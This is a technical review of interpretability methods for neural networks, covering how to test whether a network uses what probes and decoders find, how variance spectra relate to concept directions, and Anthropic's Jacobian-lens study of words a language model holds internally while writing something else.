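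A language model that reads activations can answer from its own knowledge, so testing it requires an additional control. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, this control and a reader trained with LatentQA both averaged 64% on six sets of factual questions. With Ministral 8B, the control averaged 68% and the reader 61%. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. It did about as well as the reader on most of the question sets. When the reader had knowledge that the model it was reading lacked, it tended to report that knowledge.

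False positives also need checking. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for one group of models trained on other words, so finding "book" in a description was weak evidence that a model had been trained on it.

Even a linear probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, probes identified the hidden word from the models' activations almost perfectly, but the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models. They note that the probes may have identified the individual model instead of the word. Testing the probes on a model left out of their training would distinguish between these explanations.

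## How can one tell whether the network uses what a decoder finds?

Networks can encode properties that don't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. In one type of network, a probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

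Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 63–64%, but again it was nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, after inserting an irrelevant letter c into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, although less accurately in smaller networks.

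To test whether a network uses a feature that a decoder finds, researchers change the network's activations as it runs and check whether its output changes. They can remove the feature, add more of it, or replace its value with the value from another input.

### Removing a feature

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the vectors that BERT uses to predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the directions that the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

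Almost any deletion can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the other, they supplied the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained the output layer, to check whether the missing property accounted for the drop in performance.

Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while random deletions cut it to 90%. A probe could also identify the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may have used it in earlier layers. But when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletions.

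INLP often deletes much more than the feature. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares it with two newer methods. Mean projection deletes one difference-of-means direction per label, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear probes from predicting the labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the removal of dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

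| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without the labels | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP made 779 projections in a layer with only 768 dimensions, and the same number of random projections did even more damage, so its result is not evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. The newer methods do provide such evidence, but suggest a much smaller effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels again, accuracy rose to about 97% with either newer method but only to 87% with INLP.

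*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every label. For a yes-or-no feature, the formula that achieves this usually simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average, δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means, and w is the LDA weight vector. The formula measures the feature along w but subtracts it along δ, which matters when features overlap. In the version of the two-feature layer where u and v have a cosine of 0.2, mean projection subtracts (0.6a + 0.3b)v and so removes part of a as well. LEACE subtracts only 0.3b·v, apart from noise. This may be why mean projection reduced BERT's accuracy more.

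LEACE does so little damage that researchers can apply it to every layer in turn, which keeps later layers from restoring the feature in linear form. Removing part of speech this way in LLaMA 7B raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older method raised the error to 3.24, so using it would have exaggerated the model's reliance on part of speech.

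The feature may still be present after LEACE. Suppose that u and v are orthogonal again but a and b agree in 75% of inputs. LEACE then turns 3a·u + 0.3b·v into roughly (3a − 1.5b)u. The average no longer depends on b, so a linear probe fitted to predict b returns a constant. But when a is held fixed, changing b now moves the vector by 3, five times as far as before. A later nonlinear layer could recover b perfectly.

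He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this problem in four image models. After LEACE hid one attribute of a face, a probe could still detect it among images that shared a second, correlated attribute. They also proved that if two attributes are associated, no method can hide one from linear readers both overall and within each group without destroying the linear signal for the other. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each group. An analyst testing whether a network uses an attribute can sometimes avoid this conflict by balancing the data so that the two attributes are independent.

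If performance drops more than in the random control, the later layers probably depend on the feature or on something correlated with it. If performance stays the same, they probably don't depend on the feature's linear form for the tested inputs, but they may use a nonlinear form or a copy elsewhere. A drop in performance is easier to interpret when the feature is weak, because deleting it removes little else. Deleting v from the two-feature layer removes about 1% of the variance, the same as deleting a random direction would on average. Deleting u removes 96%, so a change in the output might only reflect general damage.

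### Adding more of a feature

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations. Lampinen and colleagues steered the small network they had trained on an easy bit and on parity. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations their regression predicted with and without that feature. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference in the last hidden layer for every test input.

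Moving the activations along the parity direction flipped the network's answer on parity for every input, but left its answers on the easy bit unchanged unless the move was extremely large. Moving them along the easy bit's direction flipped all the answers on the easy bit and none on parity. The network therefore used both directions, each for its own output.

Parity needed a smaller push, and the two-feature layer shows why. If a later step decides each feature by the sign of its projection, an input with b = −1 needs a push of only 0.3 along v to reach the threshold, while an input with a = −1 needs a push of 3 along u.

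A weak feature may therefore be less robust. A random disturbance of length 3, about as long as the activation vector, is equivalent to the earlier noise of 0.3 per unit. It would flip b in roughly 16% of inputs and almost never flip a. A deliberate push along v could flip b at a tenth of that length, although someone who controls only the network's input would have to find an input that produces the push. Lampinen and colleagues raise lower robustness only as a possibility. Robustness also depends on the kind of damage, since deleting the top principal components of their network's activations harmed the easy feature first.

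Small changes to a large model's activations may barely affect its output. In early experiments on GPT-2, an Apollo Research author who posts as Stefan pushed activations from an early layer in random directions. The output barely changed until the activation vector had turned by about 40 degrees. Activation vectors drawn at random showed no such plateau. One possible explanation is that the network suppresses small errors caused by superposition, but Stefan warns that there may be trivial explanations. By comparison, flipping b turns the vector in the two-feature layer by only about 11 degrees.

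A null result from a small push is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a feature. Stefan found that pushes towards other real activations took effect sooner than random ones, but later doubted this result because of problems with the baseline. A good test includes a step as large as the feature's natural difference, which is 0.6 for b. If the output changes as expected, the later layers respond to that direction. If it changes only after a much larger step, those layers may never respond that way to ordinary inputs.

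### Swapping a feature between inputs

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with values from another input, so each value is one that the network has produced itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activations into that component.
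3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling the location. To test a single direction v, researchers swap only the projection onto it. If h_A is the activation vector from the first prompt and h_B the one from the second, the patched vector is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Everything orthogonal to v stays as it was in the second run. Researchers have made similar swaps in J-space, the part of a language model's activations tied to words the model is disposed to output.

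A successful swap shows that, for these two inputs, changing this projection can switch the answer from one input's to the other's. A failed swap may mean that later layers ignore the direction, that the two inputs hardly differ along it, or that the network also holds the information elsewhere. Swapping an entire component doesn't require choosing a direction, but it can't show which of the component's features changed the answer.

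### Patching a path the network does not use

A successful swap can also mislead. Suppose a network ignores v, so b has no effect on its output. Let z be a direction orthogonal to v along which the activations hardly vary, but which would affect the output if they did. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like v disconnected and one like z dormant. Their illusion arises when researchers patch along the combination

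(v + z)/√2

Two inputs with different values of b differ by 0.6 along v but do not differ along z. Swapping their projections onto the combined direction moves the activations by 0.3 along v and 0.3 along z. The movement along v has no effect, but the movement along z can change the output. The network then behaves as if it used b, although the patch has activated a path that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

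The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for whichever direction changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search in a task where a model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 hidden units to a 768-entry vector, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. The team considers the residual stream less prone to the illusion, and further experiments supported the role of a direction they found there.

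Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive, desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

The objection may well apply to the definition, but the algebra still shows that a successful patch is not enough to establish that the network uses the direction. An analyst can test this by splitting the direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they can read, and patching each separately. If the network uses the direction, patching the readable part alone should still change the answer. In the example, patching v alone has no effect because the network ignores v, and patching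 z alone has no effect because the two inputs have the same value along z.

### When one cause hides another

Removal can miss a cause if a network has more than one way to produce the same answer. Suppose it answers YES whenever it detects x or y. If an input contains both, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, but removing both changes it to NO.

Strong steering creates the opposite problem. Adding a lot of x makes the network answer YES to every input, which suggests that x explains its YES answers, even if y produces 90% of them in ordinary use. It also hides the effect of y, because the network now answers YES whether or not y is present.

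In a closely related case, which philosophers call causal preemption, one cause produces an effect and so prevents a backup cause from producing it. Language models can have such backups. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some normally inactive components take over when researchers disable an earlier one. The earlier component then looks unimportant, even though the model uses it in ordinary runs.

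Analysts can reduce these errors by removing candidates together as well as separately, though joint removal helps only if they have already found both causes. They can also keep steering within the natural range and measure the output scores, since the score for YES can fall even when the answer stays the same.

### Features that nobody has tested

All these tests start with a candidate. If PCA reveals u but not v, an intervention can confirm that the network uses a, but it provides no information about b. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) ask whether the methods used to find candidates favour features that serve certain kinds of computation. Causal tests can reject false candidates, but they cannot correct such a bias because they do not find the features that those methods miss.

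A partial remedy is to keep only the confirmed directions and replace everything else with its average. If the network's behaviour changes, the set of directions may be incomplete, although the replacement itself can also disrupt the network. If the behaviour stays the same, the directions are sufficient for the tested inputs but may not be for others, as with the simplified transformers that failed on harder test sets.

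More thorough behavioural testing makes such gaps easier to find. If a missing feature matters in 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such inputs. With a sample of 300, the chance is 5%. Testing on rare, difficult and unfamiliar inputs can reveal a gap sooner, provided the missing feature matters in those inputs.

Behavioural tests can also suggest new properties to look for without relying on variance. An analyst can change one property of the input at a time and record whether the output changes. If the output depends on the parity of four bits, the analyst knows to look for parity. Every layer that all the information must pass through has to contain enough information to determine parity, however little variance that information accounts for. But these tests would not reveal intermediate results that the network computes, such as the sum of the four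 bits.

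## Do large language models put concepts in low-variance directions?

In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, one of two equally useful features accounted for only 5% of the variance. A large language model represents far more than two features, so almost any single concept must account for a small share of the variance. The more interesting claim is that concepts lie in directions with less variance than the model's other directions. Whether this is true depends on what "variance" refers to.

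### The variance spectrum

A layer's variance spectrum lists the variances of its principal components from largest to smallest. Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that this spectrum declines roughly as a power law in transformers. The variance of component i is proportional to i^(−α), with α below 1 and rising gradually from layer to layer. Because the decline is slow, the low-variance components together hold a lot of variance. If a layer had 4,096 dimensions and an α of 0.8, the first component would hold 4.6% of the variance, the top tenth of the components 56%, and the bottom half 16%.

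Real spectra can be far more lopsided because a few units have extremely large values. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel called such units rogue dimensions and argued that they obscure the quality of a model's representations. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them to how often tokens occur in the training data. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and others described massive activations in large language models. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), that work found single units with values a thousand to a million times larger than typical activations, mostly at delimiters and at the special token that starts a text.

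Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, the middle blocks barely change them, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding similar values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the output of the early block for an affected unit is approximately

λ(s·h)²

where h is the block's normalised input and s is a fixed direction. The affected units have a very large λ and nearly the same s, so an input that points along s makes them all spike together. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, attribute the trigger to a single input channel, whose position is fixed for each model.

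Massive activations carry almost no information about the text. After normalisation, the tokens that have them look nearly the same whatever the input, so Sun and colleagues compare these activations to extra parameters of the model. Attention heads use these tokens as sinks. When a head has nothing to add, it attends to the first token, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also connects massive activations to a model's resistance to adversarial changes in its input. However, Sun and colleagues could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks without making language modelling worse.

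A single token with massive activations can dominate the spectrum. Let M be the squared length of its activation vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' vectors in the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, when the average vector is not subtracted. If the first token has length 1,000 and 100 others have length 10, that share is at least 99%. Everything that distinguishes the other 100 tokens accounts for at most the remaining 1%. Leaving the first token out of the analysis would increase the share of every feature in the other tokens about a hundredfold without changing the features themselves.

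They also tested this by preventing the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token. The attention sinks disappeared, and the spectrum no longer collapsed onto one direction.

The last layer has a largely separate set of outlier dimensions, which do affect predictions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that these dimensions push predictions towards frequent tokens, and that the other dimensions can together outweigh them when a different token is needed.

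### What *Concepts Whisper* measured

*Concepts Whisper*, by Acharya and colleagues, makes the broadest claim that concepts avoid high-variance directions. They examined 27 concepts in 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each concept was defined by pairs of words that differ in grammatical form or in a simple aspect of meaning. For every model, they used the difference of means between the two sides of the pairs as the concept's direction. In a few models, they also used sparse autoencoder entries and the weights of linear probes.

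To locate a concept direction w in a variance spectrum, they used a measure called the spectral centre of mass:

1. Order the directions of the spectrum from highest to lowest variance.
2. Project w onto each in turn and add up the squared projections until they reach half of w's squared length.
3. Report the share of the total variance held by the directions used so far.

A random vector projects about equally onto every direction, so it reaches half its squared length about halfway down the list. By then, the directions have covered 0.758 of the variance on average. The average for concepts was 0.926, but it varied a lot between models:

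| Model | Concepts | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |

The gap in Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.001 before rounding, and it was negative in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE. A second measure, the Gini deviation, is zero when a vector's squared length is distributed across directions in proportion to their variance, and negative when more of it lies in low-variance directions. It was negative for concepts in all 17 models, but it is also negative for random vectors, because most directions have little variance. In 13 models, concepts had more of their squared length in low-variance directions than random vectors of equal length did.

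The other two extraction methods provide weaker evidence than their small p-values suggest. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe weights had a Gini deviation of −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random vectors, and the probes failed on Gemma-2-9b.

Acharya and colleagues also split concept vectors into their parts along the top and bottom tenth of the directions. They added one part at a time to four layers of a model and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. At one strength, the top part raised Gemma-2-2b's perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. In settings where neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, the top part raised it significantly more than the bottom part in four of five models, and the bottom part raised it significantly more in none. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported the effect in three of the five models, at strengths they chose after seeing the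 results.

They suggest that syntax occupies the high-variance directions and meaning the low-variance ones. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify parts of speech in 500 English sentences, again using only the top or bottom tenth of the directions. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but the bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models. Classifiers that used every direction reached 78–86% accuracy, compared with 51–64% for either tenth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bottom tenth scored 62.5%, while random sets of the same number of directions scored 60.2%. Information about syntax therefore seems to be spread across all the directions, with slightly more at one end.

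### Variance of what?

The spectrum in *Concepts Whisper* is not the spectrum of the activations. It comes from the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token as the next word, the model takes the dot product of its output vector g with the final activation vector. For a direction d, the variance in question is the average of

(g·d)²

over the whole vocabulary. This is the average squared change in a token's score after a step of length one along d, ignoring the final normalisation. "Low variance" therefore means that the output layer barely responds to the direction. It says nothing about how much the activations vary along it.

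Variance among the output vectors and variance in the activations can be completely unrelated. Suppose every output vector in a model built on the two-feature layer points along v. The output vectors then have zero variance along u, yet feature a, which lies along u, accounts for 96.4% of the variance in the activations. Quemy found a milder mismatch in GPT-2, where the output weights responded unusually weakly to the final layer's highest-variance directions.

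Steering along the top directions should disrupt predictions more whether or not those directions encode syntax, because they are by definition the ones that change the output scores most.

The way the researchers collected the activations raises two further problems. They presented words in isolation, which places each word at or near the start of the text, where massive activations and attention sinks occur. Some of the difference between two words may reflect this position. They also took the main measurements at the final layer, after which only normalisation and the output layer remain. Any part of a concept that the output layer does not use can then affect the next token only through the length of the vector. The revised paper partly addresses the second problem by including measurements from other layers. The pattern also appears halfway through the models, where the average Gini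 deviation was −0.295, compared with −0.009 for the input embeddings and −0.277 at the end.

*Concepts Whisper* is a preprint, and there appears to be no peer-reviewed version or independent replication.

### Measurements of the activations themselves

In an independent study, *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did compare concept directions with the activations' own variance. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, they generated pairs of stories with the same premise and characters, one story expressing each concept, and used the difference of means as the concept pair's direction. They then measured how much activations vary between tokens along 64 of these directions in Qwen3-8B, the same model that had a spectral centre of mass of 1.000. Activations varied more along the concept directions than along random ones,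 the opposite of what the name *Concepts Whisper* suggests.

A direction's variance was related to how the model processed that direction. When Scherbakov and colleagues pushed the input of a middle feed-forward block along a random direction, the block's output typically cancelled 34% of the push, compared with 19% for a concept direction. In the middle blocks, concept directions behaved almost exactly like principal components with the same variance. If this holds more widely, concepts in directions of very low activation variance would shrink faster through the middle layers.

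The two studies may still be compatible, because they examined different kinds of concepts. Acharya and colleagues studied contrasts between words, while honesty or warmth can affect a whole story. Directions tied to single words that distinguish the two kinds of story varied about as little as random directions. Averaging over the tokens of each story may also favour properties that persist through it, which tend to vary more from one story to the next.

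The analysis covers one model and 32 stories. It also measures all the variation along a direction, not just the variation due to the concept. The directions for warmth and empathy, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the variance along one includes most of the variance due to the other. The variance due to warmth alone could be much smaller.

### Directions that the output layer barely reads

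Other papers study the directions at the bottom of the spectrum in *Concepts Whisper*. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) uses the term "dark subspace" for the 5% of directions to which the output layer responds least. They are called dark because they have little effect on the output, not because activations along them are small. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that directions of this kind account for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm. The first token's vector lies almost entirely within the dark subspace, where attention can use its massive activations without disturbing the output scores.

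Models also use such directions to adjust their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that about a dozen of GPT-2's 768 directions have almost no direct effect on the output scores, and that certain units write almost exclusively to them. These units make the activation vector longer, and the final normalisation then scales the whole vector down, which shrinks the scores. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 4, which gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98%. If the added length halves every score, the difference falls to 2 and the probability to 88%.

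The dark subspace does more than this in the middle layers, where later layers can still use it. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, gave models sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. They swapped the dark components between sequences over four consecutive layers, leaving the first token unchanged to preserve its attention sink. In Qwen3-8B, swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero. As a control, they swapped enough components from the middle of the spectrum to do the same damage to ordinary language modelling, and copying remained largely intact.

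They also gave models passages containing false facts, to see whether the models would answer from the passage or from their own knowledge. This time, they shuffled the components between positions in the text at layers 20–23. The table shows how often the models preferred the passage's answer in the first two tests and the true answer in the third, which had no passage.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
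|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B thus relies heavily on these directions to use information from the text, but hardly at all to recall facts about cities. The effect in Llama is much smaller. Kuleshova and colleagues also made both models follow the passage more often by moderately strengthening the dark components. An analysis that translates activations into words through the output layer would miss most of this activity, regardless of its variance.

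### What follows for large models

Most individual concepts in a large model probably have a small share of the variance, because the model represents so many. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, even a direction with ten times the average variance holds only about 0.24% of the total.

There is no good evidence that models specifically favour low-variance directions for concepts. *Concepts Whisper* supports a different conclusion, that in most of the models tested, directions for word-level contrasts lean away from the directions to which the output layer responds most. The one direct comparison with activation variance suggests that concepts favour higher-variance directions, at least for broad concepts in one model. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure how much variance each concept's value explains, using words in running text, several layers, and both word-level contrasts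 and broad concepts. They would also need to report results with and without the tokens that have massive activations.

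## Can a language model hold a concept internally while writing about something else?

A direction that the output layer barely reads can still affect what a model writes, because later layers may convert it into a form that the output layer does read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used this fact to look for words that a model is disposed to say but is not saying. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude's activations contain such words while it copies out an unrelated sentence. In other tasks, swapping such words in the activations often changed the model's answers, although they account for little of the activations' variance.

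### The Jacobian lens

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how strongly an activation at one layer disposes the model to say each token in its vocabulary, now or later:

1. Take the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a small change to it would alter the final layer's vectors at position t and at every later position t′. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
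2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. This gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation vector by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's own output layer, which scores every token.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where the rows of W_U are the model's output vectors, one per token. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction at layer ℓ tied to one token. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that a researcher can read.

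The lens weights a direction by its effect on later layers, not by its variance. In the two-feature layer, h = 3a·u + 0.3b·v + noise, suppose that u has no effect on the later layers and that they map v to 10w, where w is the output direction of some word. Apart from noise, the lens then maps h to 3b·w, so the word's score depends only on b, even though the a term in h has a hundred times the variance of the b term.

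Averaging over contexts is meant to separate an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular text. But if a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the lens does not detect it.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The older logit lens applies the output layer directly to an intermediate activation, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, as if the later layers changed nothing. In the example above, it would not detect b if w were orthogonal to u and v. The tuned lens fits a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output, so it may report the answer before the model has computed it.

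Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the tuned lens and the logit lens on a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth), and the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered those steps best, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which it is not designed to do.

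*J-Space* (2026), an independent technical article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model. After the words "the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The example is a single prompt, and the article did not test whether the model used the "spiders" direction.

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether these layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to read that content.

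### From the lens to the J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can add up to any activation vector whatsoever. Calling everything they span a special part of the activations would therefore exclude nothing. Gurnee and colleagues instead allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative coefficients:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

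The J-space is the set of all points that can be written in this way, usually with k no larger than 25. An algorithm searches for the k vectors and coefficients whose sum is closest to h. That sum is the J-space component of h, and the rest of h is the remainder. The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, once about 25 J-lens vectors are in use, adding another typically improves the fit no more than a random direction would.

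With that many vectors, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what a random set of the same size explained. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the component occupies 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

The active J-lens vectors' small share of the variance is partly a consequence of the definition. If activations varied equally in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional layer, any 25 orthogonal directions fixed in advance would account for 0.6% of the variance, whatever their role. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because sparse autoencoders explain most of a layer's variance with a few dozen to a few hundred active entries. But training selects those entries to explain variance, whereas J-lens vectors come from effects on the output. The active J-lens vectors also explain more variance than random directions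 do, so their small share is not evidence that the model represents these words in unusually low-variance directions.

### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two words within the same activation. Let the columns of V be the J-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby". The patched activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

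Here V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the strength of each word, and σ swaps the two strengths. Everything orthogonal to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

To test whether directions outside the J-space might work equally well, they also built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component made up of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Yet swapping along this component moved the new item into the model's top five answers in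 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size, so the contrast between 59% and 5% shows which directions are more effective per unit of length, not how much each part contributes at its natural strength. A component with 6.5% of a vector's squared length is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Scaling it up makes it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the concept vector.

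A related experiment partly answers this concern. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought into its activations and asked it to report any it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning when asked but did not write the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, the J-space components produced correct reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors. The remainders produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

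### Copying a sentence with something else in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked high too. Words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery" ranked first at intermediate layers. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same token went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven".

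In a larger set of trials, a trial was a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any copied token. Even by this generous criterion, the success rate was close to zero when the model had no instruction about the target. When the model was told to think about the target, it succeeded in a substantial fraction of trials, and larger models tended to do better. When it was told to ignore the target as irrelevant, the success rate was lower but still above zero.

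The baseline prompts never mentioned the target concept. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues add prompts that mention it without any instruction, and this alone put it in the J-space on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised that rate only a little, and telling it not to think about the concept left the rate about the same. Much of the effect could therefore be priming. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents these experiments as evidence that Claude can control its J-space on request, but leaves out the comparison with a bare mention. The "ignore" condition is better evidence of control, because it reduced the rate well below that of a bare mention in every model.

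The word "holding" may also suggest more continuity than there is. The instruction stays in the model's context, so attention can read it again at every copied token, and the model doesn't have to carry the concept from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues likewise note that the J-space doesn't need to maintain its contents because of attention. The copying experiments only read activations, so they don't show that the concept has any effect while the model copies.

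An instruction can change the J-space without changing how the model encodes the text. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, from which they had removed the J-space component, hardly moved. The same pattern held for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. Text that actually had the imagined property moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, but did not always bring the property's name into the J-space. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" ranked far down the lens's list. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the property.

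The model could also represent two things at once while copying, within limits. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, it often represented both at the same token, about as often as chance would predict. A concept and an arithmetic answer shared a token much less often. When one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. The model represented the answer somewhere in the copied text in 95% of trials when it had only the arithmetic to do, and in 72% when it also had to concentrate on a concept.

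### Unspoken steps in reasoning

Questions that need an intermediate step give stronger evidence that the model uses words it holds internally but doesn't write. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer names it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the answer implied by the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

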